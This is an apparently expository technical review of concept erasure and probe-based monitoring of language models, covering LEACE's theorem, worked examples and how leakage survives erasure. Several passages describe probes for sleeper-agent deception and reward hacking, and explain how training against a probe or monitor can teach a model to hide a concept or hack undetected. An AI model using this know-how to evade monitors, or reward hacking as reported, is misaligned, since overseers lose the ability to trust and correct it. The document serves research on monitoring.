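# Whether concept erasure and probe-based monitoring survive a model that adapts around them

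## Concepts in activations, erasers and probes

Concept erasure and probe-based monitoring both work on a neural network's internal state rather than its output. Concept erasure edits that state so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a chosen property in it, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Probe-based monitoring uses a small classifier to detect a property in the internal state, such as whether an answer is deceptive, and raises an alarm when the classifier's score is high. Researchers fit both to one version of a model. Developers then continue training the model, and every change to its weights can alter the internal state that the eraser or classifier was built for.

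### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token or one input. Activations change with the input, whereas weights are numbers that are adjusted in training and then stay fixed. Below, X stands for the activations and Z for the concept, meaning any labelled property of inputs or outputs, such as gender or harmfulness.

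Activations carry a great deal of information about a model's computation, but people can't readily interpret the raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A layer's activation, a list of *d* numbers, is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting sliders, one for each direction the model has learned. The best-known example of a concept direction comes from word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed gender vector to "king" gave roughly "queen".

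The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that how far it holds depends on the concept, the model and the layer. One of its examples is a small model that earlier researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to predict from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the same researchers instead labelled each stone as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%, which showed that the activations already encoded the board state in a linear form that the black and white labels had missed.

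The hypothesis also has exceptions. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. In two models, researchers found a linear representation for the relation between a country and its capital but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, but there is plenty of support for the weak version, that some features are. Lee and colleagues note that evidence from one model does not necessarily apply to another with different training data. This matters for erasers and probes because further training makes a model, to some degree, a different model.

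### Computing a direction

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that four labelled inputs were available, two with the concept and two without.

| Activation | Concept present | Score along difference of means | Score of linear probe | Activation after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| (4, 3) | yes | 4 | 1 | (2, 3) |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | −1 | (2, 1) |
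| (2, 3) | no | 2 | −1 | (2, 3) |

The difference of means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Here that is (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0), an arrow along the first axis. An activation's score is its component along this arrow, which in this example is its first number. The method needs no training, but it gives the same score, 2, to one input with the concept and one without it.

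A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. A linear probe has a weight vector *w* and a bias *b*, and outputs σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training a language model works the same way, with billions of weights in place of *w* and *b*. On the four points above, the direction of *w* settles at (1, −1), so the score is the first number minus the second, and the two groups separate cleanly.

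The second number has the same average in both groups, so it drops out of the difference of means. The probe still uses it, because the two numbers rise and fall together within each group and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation. The two methods can therefore give different directions on the same data.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well such scores work. It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has four such pairs. The difference of means ranks three correctly and ties one, for an AUROC of 0.875, and the linear probe ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an AUROC of 0.998 does not establish that a probe has identified malicious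 content. A probe can score well by picking up a shortcut that happens to go with the label in the test data. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not provide the threshold that an alarm needs.

An eraser for the same example could set the first number to its overall average, 2, for every input. The two groups then consist of identical points, so nothing can tell them apart. In real activations, however, an edit can make the two groups' averages equal while leaving other differences between them.

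Probes in practical use are trained the same way on a larger scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains them. The researchers run labelled prompts through the model, save one activation per token from a layer near the middle, and fit the probe with 1,000 passes of gradient descent over the whole training set. Their simplest version is linear and averages *w*·*x* over all the tokens of a prompt. Other versions put a small neural network before the averaging, or take the highest score instead of the mean so that the rest of a long text does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

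### What erasers and monitors are for

*LEACE* (2023), named after the erasure formula it introduced, gives two reasons for erasing a concept. The first is fairness. A system that sorts job applications should not rely on gender or race, and an eraser can remove those properties from the vectors the system receives. The second is interpretability. If removing a concept changes a model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model was relying on the concept. The paper includes an experiment for each reason. One was on gender bias in the vectors of BERT, an older language model, and the other erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models to measure how much they depended on it. The formula guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess.

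AI systems increasingly work as agents that run code and use tools with little supervision, and developers use monitors to notice when one makes a mistake or does something nobody authorised. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second language model now commonly does the monitoring by reading the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. This takes a lot of computing, and the second model works only from what the agent has written down or done.

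A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their best probes performed about as well as a language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the doubtful 8% to a language model gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put such probes into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe can therefore fail because its inputs change, even if the model doesn't, and any test of what further training does to a probe has to separate that cause from the effects of the training.

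Researchers have been probing for deception for some time. In earlier work, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models it had trained to turn to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared. The researchers fitted linear probes on little more than a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes predicted when a model would turn harmful with an AUROC above 99%, without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

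The most active current use of probes is against reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the test that grades it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies linear classifiers to features of the residual stream to estimate reward hacking at every token, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the answer is complete. The largest claims come from Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells such monitors. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and three agent benchmarks.

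Those percentages measure how often the models hacked, not how often a probe caught them. They also use a broad definition of hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem afresh. To study the internal signal, Goodfire found a direction by difference of means from simple synthetic examples of code, then looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. The top results included a passage about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests and another about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Neither is about the kind of code used to find the direction, which makes it more plausible that the direction tracks cheating in general. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch hacks that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. Since the company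 has a product to sell, independent replication would be useful.

### Encoding and use

A successful probe shows that a model encodes a concept, meaning that Z can be read from X. The model uses the concept only if its output depends on it, which the probe does not show. For example, a model may well encode whether an arithmetic problem uses British or American spelling and give the same answer either way.

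A model may carry information about Z without using it. But as *LEACE* argues, a model whose output depends on Z must carry information about Z in its hidden states, so removing all of that information would also stop the model from using Z. An eraser removes only the information that a given class of readers can find, so we can conclude that the model cannot use Z only if those readers are powerful enough compared with the model. Linear readers are weaker than the many nonlinear layers that come after the edit. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, lists ways a visual cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still influence the decision: the network may encode the cue's effects nonlinearly, spread them over other units, or have already worked them into later computation.

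Whether a model uses a concept or only encodes it matters once training resumes. If the task depends on the concept, training favors keeping it available in some form, even after an eraser is applied. If the model encodes the concept without using it, the task does not reward preserving the encoding, and a probe that depends on it may stop detecting the concept.

### Three ways a model can change

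Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It often has nothing to do with erasers or probes. For example, a company might adapt a general chat model to legal documents, using a loss that measures only the quality of the legal text. The activations shift as a side effect, so a probe fitted beforehand may lose accuracy. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calls this problem monitor staleness and treats it separately.

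An eraser can also stay in place during training, so that each activation passes through it on the way to the next layer. If knowing Z helps with the task, any weight change that gets Z past the eraser lowers the loss, and gradient descent tends to find such changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that the concept moved to a new direction when the eraser was fixed, and into a form that linear probes could not read when the eraser was refitted often. This is called circumvention, a term that does not imply intent by the model.

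A developer can also train a model against a probe's score by making the score part of what training optimises. Sometimes this is done through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Using a probe's score is appealing when checking the truth is difficult. Goodfire, for example, has built probes that pick out the factual claims in a long answer and classify each as true or false from the activations alone. But a model can improve its score from such a probe either by making fewer false claims or by learning to represent them in a way the probe no longer recognises. Monitors that read text have a similar weakness. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the hacks a monitor catches can teach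 a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

A low probe score after training can therefore mean that the model has lost the concept or stopped the behaviour, or that it still represents the concept in a form the old probe cannot detect. The question is how much of an eraser's guarantee and a probe's accuracy remains after each of these kinds of training, and whether a new probe fitted to the changed model can detect what the old one misses.

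## What linear erasure guarantees

How much of an eraser's guarantee still holds after training depends on what the guarantee covers. The standard guarantee for linear erasers is linear guardedness, which covers all linear predictors but only one set of activations X and one set of labels Z.

### The definition and its equivalents

A linear reader is a function f(x) = Ax + b that turns an activation into one score for each value of the concept. A loss measures how badly those scores fit the true label. *LEACE* considers every nonnegative loss that is convex in the scores, including cross-entropy and squared error. Convex means that the loss at the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their two losses. Activations X linearly guard a concept Z if, for every such loss, X is among the worst possible inputs for predicting Z with a linear reader. This is equivalent to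 saying that no linear reader of X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which is all a reader can make from an input that is always zero.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) introduced the idea of guardedness. It measured how much a given class of predictors can lower the cross-entropy loss by using X instead of guessing without it. X is guarded if that reduction is smaller than some ε. The definition in *LEACE* requires the reduction to be zero for all convex losses.

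No one could check every reader and every loss directly. *LEACE* proves that, for a concept with a finite number of values, the following conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- For every convex loss, no linear reader improves on the best constant guess.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label indicator (a variable that is 1 for one value of Z and 0 otherwise).
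- Every linear reader has the same average output for every value of the concept.

Equal averages are easy to compute, and the proof that they suffice is short. It rests on Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear reader f(x) = Ax + b and any convex loss L. Then

E[L(AX + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(A·E[X | Z] + b, Z)] = E[L(A·E[X] + b, Z)].

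The inequality follows from applying Jensen's inequality within each class, which replaces each activation with its class average. The equality holds because we assumed that all class averages equal the overall average E[X]. On the right, the reader outputs the constant A·E[X] + b for every input, so some constant guess does at least as well as any given reader.

For the converse, suppose a fraction *p* of inputs have a binary concept Z, and start with a probe that always guesses *p*. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the probe's weights is E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the difference of means. If δ is not zero, a small step of the weights along δ lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not optimal.

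The theorem covers only convex losses, which excludes accuracy and AUROC, so a linear score can sometimes still detect the concept in guarded data. Suppose the activation is a single number and half the inputs have the concept. With the concept, the number is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Without it, the number is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so X linearly guards Z, and a probe trained with cross-entropy ends up guessing. But the rule "positive means the concept is present" is right 90% of the time, and the raw number has an AUROC of 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on guarded data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, but other linear scores may do better.

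### The LEACE formula

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix and c is a constant vector. The covariance of its output with the labels Z is PΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the covariance of X and Z, so the edit guards Z exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. For a binary concept, P must send the difference between the two class means to zero. Many matrices do that, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. Among the affine edits that guard Z, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

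Write μ for the average activation, Σ for the covariance matrix of X, and W for Σ^(−1/2), with a pseudoinverse if Σ is singular. The formula subtracts a correction from *x* in three steps:

1. Whiten. Compute W(x − μ). The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. Project. Keep only the component of the whitened vector that lies in the span of WΣ_XZ, the directions that correlate with the concept. Call this orthogonal projection Q.
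3. Unwhiten. Multiply by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from *x*.

Together these give r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

The case where μ is zero and Σ is invertible shows why whitening gives the smallest edit. The original activation is then W⁺(WX), and the edited activation can be written as B(WX) for some matrix B. Because the covariance of WX is the identity, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared entries of B − W⁺. The smallest edit therefore uses the matrix B closest to W⁺ among those whose rows are orthogonal to the span of WΣ_XZ. Projecting each row of W⁺ onto the orthogonal complement of that span gives B = W⁺(I − Q), which is the formula above. Each row is a separate problem, so the answer stays the same if some coordinates matter more than others in measuring the change.

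When the concept is binary and Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The vector Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe direction to determine how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the difference of means. These two directions generally differ, so the projection is oblique, meaning that it moves points onto a subspace along lines that are not perpendicular to that subspace.

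Guardedness determines which direction an eraser must collapse but not which subspace the points land on, and choosing that subspace well avoids some of the damage. Earlier work had assumed that an eraser should project orthogonally, because an orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, removing the component along the concept direction is the same as the LEACE edit.

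### A worked example

Suppose that half the inputs have the concept, that the average activation is (1, 0) with it and (−1, 0) without it, and that the covariance matrix over all inputs is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The overall mean is zero and δ = (2, 0). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it correlates with the first. Since Σ⁻¹δ = (4/3, −2/3), the formula measures x₁ − x₂/2 and subtracts that amount from the first coordinate:

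r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂).

Both class averages move to (0, 0), so the result is guarded. The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Orthogonal projection, which drops the first coordinate, also guards the concept, but its mean squared change is E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE changes the data less because it replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. This keeps the part of x₁ that can be recovered without using any difference between the class averages.

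For example, whitening maps the point (3, 1) to about (2.15, 0.15). The part of that vector along the concept direction is about (1.97, −0.53). Unwhitening that part gives (2.5, 0), and subtracting this from (3, 1) leaves (0.5, 1).

The eraser set the first number to 2 in each of the four labelled points used earlier to compare a probe with the difference of means, which gave a mean squared change of 2. LEACE moves (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), and (4, 3) and (2, 3) to (3, 3), which gives a mean squared change of 1.

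*LEACE* also gives a version of the eraser that makes a smaller edit but needs the label of every input when it runs. For a binary concept, this version shifts each class so that its average matches the overall average. In the example with covariance Σ, it moves each point by 1. The ordinary formula needs labels only for fitting, so it works on new, unlabeled text.

The size of the edit also depends on how many directions the concept spans. Erasing a concept with *k* values removes at most k − 1 dimensions, out of the thousands in a typical activation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the concept is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation, and the covariance matrix between the two is invertible. The only linear eraser that satisfies the condition then sends every activation to zero, even if the covariances are small.

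### Earlier methods

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction from every activation by orthogonal projection, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

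The worked example shows why INLP needs so many rounds. The best least-squares probe has direction (2, −1). Removing that direction leaves a single line along (1, 2), on which the class averages are still about 0.45 and −0.45. A second round removes this line too, so every activation becomes zero and the mean squared change to the activations is 4 instead of 1.5. INLP removes the direction that predicts the concept best, but guardedness requires removing the direction in which the averages differ. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a worse failure, in which the probe relies on a feature of the main task that merely correlates with the concept. The first projection then damages that feature and leaves the concept untouched.

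*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, which treats erasure as a game. One side chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to maximise it. The game is hard to solve because the set of such projections is not convex, so R-LACE searches the smallest convex set that contains them, alternating gradient steps for the two sides. In vectors from a frozen BERT model, removing one direction cut gender-prediction accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession stayed near 79%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions for a similar effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%.

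*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a simpler method, a single projection orthogonal to the difference of class means, guarded about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The equivalences in *LEACE* later explained that this projection achieves linear guardedness exactly because it makes the class means equal. In the worked example, this edit changes the representations by 2.

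*LEACE* repeated the BERT experiment with its own formula, which ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Gender prediction fell to chance, and profession accuracy went from 79.3% to 77.3%. The paper also measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a person's true profession, taking the root mean square across professions. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the linear profession classifier on the same erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, reversing most of the reduction, while profession accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

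This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores over the whole dataset. *Null It Out* had already noted that gender can be guarded across a whole dataset yet remain predictable among the nurses in it. He et al. prove that when a binary task and a binary concept are associated, any edit that guards the concept both overall and within each task label destroys all linear information about the task.

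### Concept scrubbing

An eraser edits the activations of only one layer. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, applies the formula at every layer in order. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, edits them, runs the edited activations through the next layer, and fits the next eraser to the output. Each edit changes the distribution of activations in all later layers, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when applied together.

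INLP removes too much to be usable in this way. In one comparison, researchers erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun or a verb, for example) from BERT one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech partly predictable, whereas LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed where erasure did the most harm to BERT's predictions, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE.

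The researchers tested scrubbing on seven language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on about another 4.2 million, using tags from an automatic tagger. One control removed the same number of random directions. Another eraser, SAL, erases the same concept by orthogonal projection, without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models, in bits per byte of text; lower is better.

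| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only, no model | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech directions did a great deal of harm, while removing random directions did almost nothing. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on part-of-speech information. But LEACE and SAL guard the same labels, so comparing them shows how much of the harm can come from the eraser itself, and some of the harm under LEACE may come from the eraser too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only token frequency, so they had probably lost more than their knowledge of nouns and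 verbs. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

Scrubbing also revealed a practical problem: oblique projections can make vectors longer. In the worked example, (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). In some models, this growth built up over many layers until the activations diverged and the computation failed. The fix was to mix the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

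Researchers have since used LEACE as a measuring tool. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntactic information from translation and semantic parsing models to measure how much their output depended on it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), Pont and Garth measured how entangled two concepts were by erasing one and recording how much less a probe could then learn about the other.

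### What the theorem holds fixed

The theorem covers one class of predictors, one layer, one set of labels and one distribution of activations. If any of these changes, the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee holds only for linear readers, and nonlinear ones can often recover the concept. Even a linear classifier for some other task can reveal the concept through its choice of class. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show that this can happen when the classifier chooses among more than two classes, because picking the highest of several scores is not a linear operation.

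The guarantee applies only to the activations immediately after the edit. Later layers are nonlinear and can make leftover information linearly readable again, which is one reason to scrub every layer. The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the eraser removes covariance with Z as labelled. In the scrubbing experiments, the labels came from an automatic tagger, so the guarantee does not cover grammatical information that the tagger missed or got wrong. If Z is continuous, such as age, the guarantee holds only for squared error.

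Even with the model unchanged, researchers can only estimate the distribution. They compute μ, Σ and Σ_XZ from a sample, and the class averages are exactly equal only on that sample. He and colleagues point out that the formula guarantees a linear probe will perform at chance on the fitting data, so this result is no evidence that the eraser works. A useful test needs new data, where small differences between the averages will usually reappear.

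Training changes the distribution itself. Suppose an eraser with matrix P stays in place while the weights below it change, and the difference between the class means at its input becomes δ′. The difference at its output is then Pδ′, so the concept remains linearly guarded only if Pδ′ = 0. For a binary concept, LEACE sends only the line along the original δ to zero, in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the worked example, if the class averages drift from (±1, 0) to ±(1, 0.2), the eraser's output has averages of ±(0.1, 0.2), and a linear reader can again beat a constant guess. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) raises this problem for an encoder that keeps training under a frozen LEACE projector. The projector still removes the directions it was fitted to, but the encoder can carry the private information in others. The paper's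 remedy is to refit the projector every five epochs (passes through the training data).

*LEACE* proposed building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a network would learn its task without the erased concept. It left open whether gradient-based training would get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* has since shown, in experiments with frequent refitting, that training can do this.

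## What can still be read after linear erasure

Even in a model that never changes, a nonlinear probe can often recover a linearly guarded concept Z from the activations X. Suppose each activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the inputs fall into four clusters of equal size, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Z is the sign of x₁x₂, which is positive when the two numbers have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Both classes average to (0, 0), so X already linearly guards Z, and LEACE would leave every point unchanged.

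| Cluster | Z | Guess from "x₁ + x₂ > 1" | Score from four ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | + | − (wrong) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | − | − | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | − | − | −2 |

### Accuracy and nonlinear readers

The rule "Z is positive if x₁ + x₂ > 1" is right on three of the four clusters, whereas a constant guess is right on only two. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. If a probe turns the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 into probabilities, its average cross-entropy loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. The loss is higher because the probe is very confident in its wrong answer on (−1, −1) and only mildly confident in its three right answers. Training with cross-entropy therefore shrinks the probe's weights to zero. AUROC also fails to detect the remaining information about Z, because the points within each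 class are symmetric about zero and every linear score therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

A nonlinear reader can recover Z completely. The score |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is 2 on both positive clusters and −2 on both negative ones. A neural network can compute this score with four ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each absolute value takes two units, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The score still recovers Z if the clusters spread out, as long as no point crosses an axis, because it always equals twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with the sign of x₁x₂.

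In a language model, the layers after an eraser contain thousands of similar nonlinear units, so they could also compute this score. Kernel and quadratic erasers are meant to block nonlinear readers as well.

### An early warning from word vectors

Researchers ran into a related problem with word vectors before anyone had defined guardedness. Debiasing methods measured a word's gender bias by its component along a gender direction, such as "he" minus "she", and tried to remove that component. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two of these methods. One edited already trained vectors so that words like "nurse" had no component along the gender direction. The other trained new vectors with a loss that pushed gender information into the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

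Both methods greatly reduced bias by their own measure. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and sorted them into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that uses no labels. The groups matched gender for 92.5% of words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second. Gender can still be predicted because removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

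These methods did not achieve linear guardedness, because they removed a direction based on a few gendered words rather than the difference between the average vectors of the two groups of test words. K-means also separates two groups with a flat boundary, so much of what it found was probably linear information that LEACE would have reduced. Even so, an eraser's success on the measure it was designed for is weak evidence that other methods cannot recover the information.

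### Leakage through a classifier's output

An erased activation often goes into another classifier, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a biography. Even if a linear probe can't recover gender from the erased activation, the classifier's output can sometimes reveal it, because further processing can turn leftover information into a form that a linear probe can detect.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues studied when this happens. They first proved a protective result for two-class classifiers and readers with only two levels of confidence. If no such reader can gain more than ε by using X, none can gain more than ε by using the classifier's label. A two-level reader might output 75% on one side of a line and 25% on the other. The classifier's label also depends only on which side of a line the activation falls. A two-level reader that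 predicts Z from the label therefore either gives the same output everywhere or changes its output at the classifier's line. In both cases it is equivalent to a two-level reader of the original activations, so the same limit of ε applies.

Linear guardedness does not satisfy the assumption of this theorem. In the four-cluster example, a reader that predicts with 75% confidence on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 has a loss of 0.56, lower than the 0.69 of the best constant guess. A two-class classifier that uses this line leaks the concept, because Z is always positive when the classifier's label is positive, and negative two times out of three when the label is negative.

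Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy. Suppose that half the inputs have the concept and that no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε. Then for any two-class linear classifier, the differences between the two groups in the share of inputs given each label add up to at most 4ε. In the four-cluster example, ε is 0.25, and the classifier gives a positive label to half of the inputs with positive Z and to none of those with negative Z. The difference is 0.5 for each label, so the total is 1, which equals the limit.

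With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. A softmax classifier computes one linear score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the highest. Suppose its four classes have weights (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). At the point (1, 1) the scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 99.5%. Each of the other clusters gets its own class in the same way, so the predicted class reveals Z. Each score still has the same average for both values of Z, as the LEACE theorem requires. Z leaks through the comparison of scores, which is not a linear operation. *LEACE* notes this exception in a footnote.

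The general theorem is that if flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z, some softmax classifier produces labels that reveal Z almost completely. This matters for language models because they choose each token with a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Earlier work argued that a concept erased just before this step could not affect the output, since the last layer is linear.

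Ravfogel and colleagues tested their theory on about 393,000 short biographies. They took BERT's final-layer activation for each one, reduced it to 256 dimensions and removed gender with R-LACE. Linear probes then predicted gender less than 2 percentage points more accurately than guessing the majority. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions also revealed little about gender across 15 pairs of professions. They then trained classifiers specifically to produce labels that reveal gender. With two classes, the labels revealed some information about gender, and with four to eight, gender could be recovered almost completely. Labels that reveal gender therefore exist, but ordinary profession classifiers may never produce them unless training rewards it.

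### Leakage once the task label is known

A reader may have information beyond the activation. In the four-cluster example, suppose the task is to predict the sign of x₁, and call this label Y. Y and x₂ are each independent of Z, but x₂ has the same sign as Z when Y is positive and the opposite sign when Y is negative. Anyone who knows Y can therefore read Z from x₂ without error, even if an eraser has kept only x₂ and so made the activation fully independent of Z.

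He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. Their main proposition covers a binary task and a binary concept that are associated, which means that the difference β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) is not zero. If X linearly guards Z, no linear score *s* can have both of these properties:

- Among inputs with the same Y, the average of *s* does not depend on Z.
- The average of *s* differs between Y = 1 and Y = 0, so *s* carries linear information about the task.

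To prove this, let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores for Y = 1 and Y = 0. If the first property holds, the average score among inputs with Z = z is g₀ + P(Y = 1 | Z = z)(g₁ − g₀), so the averages for the two values of Z differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, which rules out the second property.

A similar argument applies to nonlinear scores if X is fully independent of Z. So when the task and the concept are associated, even a perfect eraser must either remove all information about the task or leave some information about Z for anyone who knows Y. When β is zero, the proposition does not apply, but conditional leakage can still occur, as in the four clusters. For a binary concept, LEACE removes only one direction, so it can eliminate the linear differences within both task labels only if both differences lie along that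 direction.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers ran the images through a chest X-ray model and applied LEACE to its activations. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, readers given only the erased activations reached 0.804. These activations still contained information about treatment history beyond the diagnosis, which alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Among patients with the same diagnosis, readers also given the diagnosis reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

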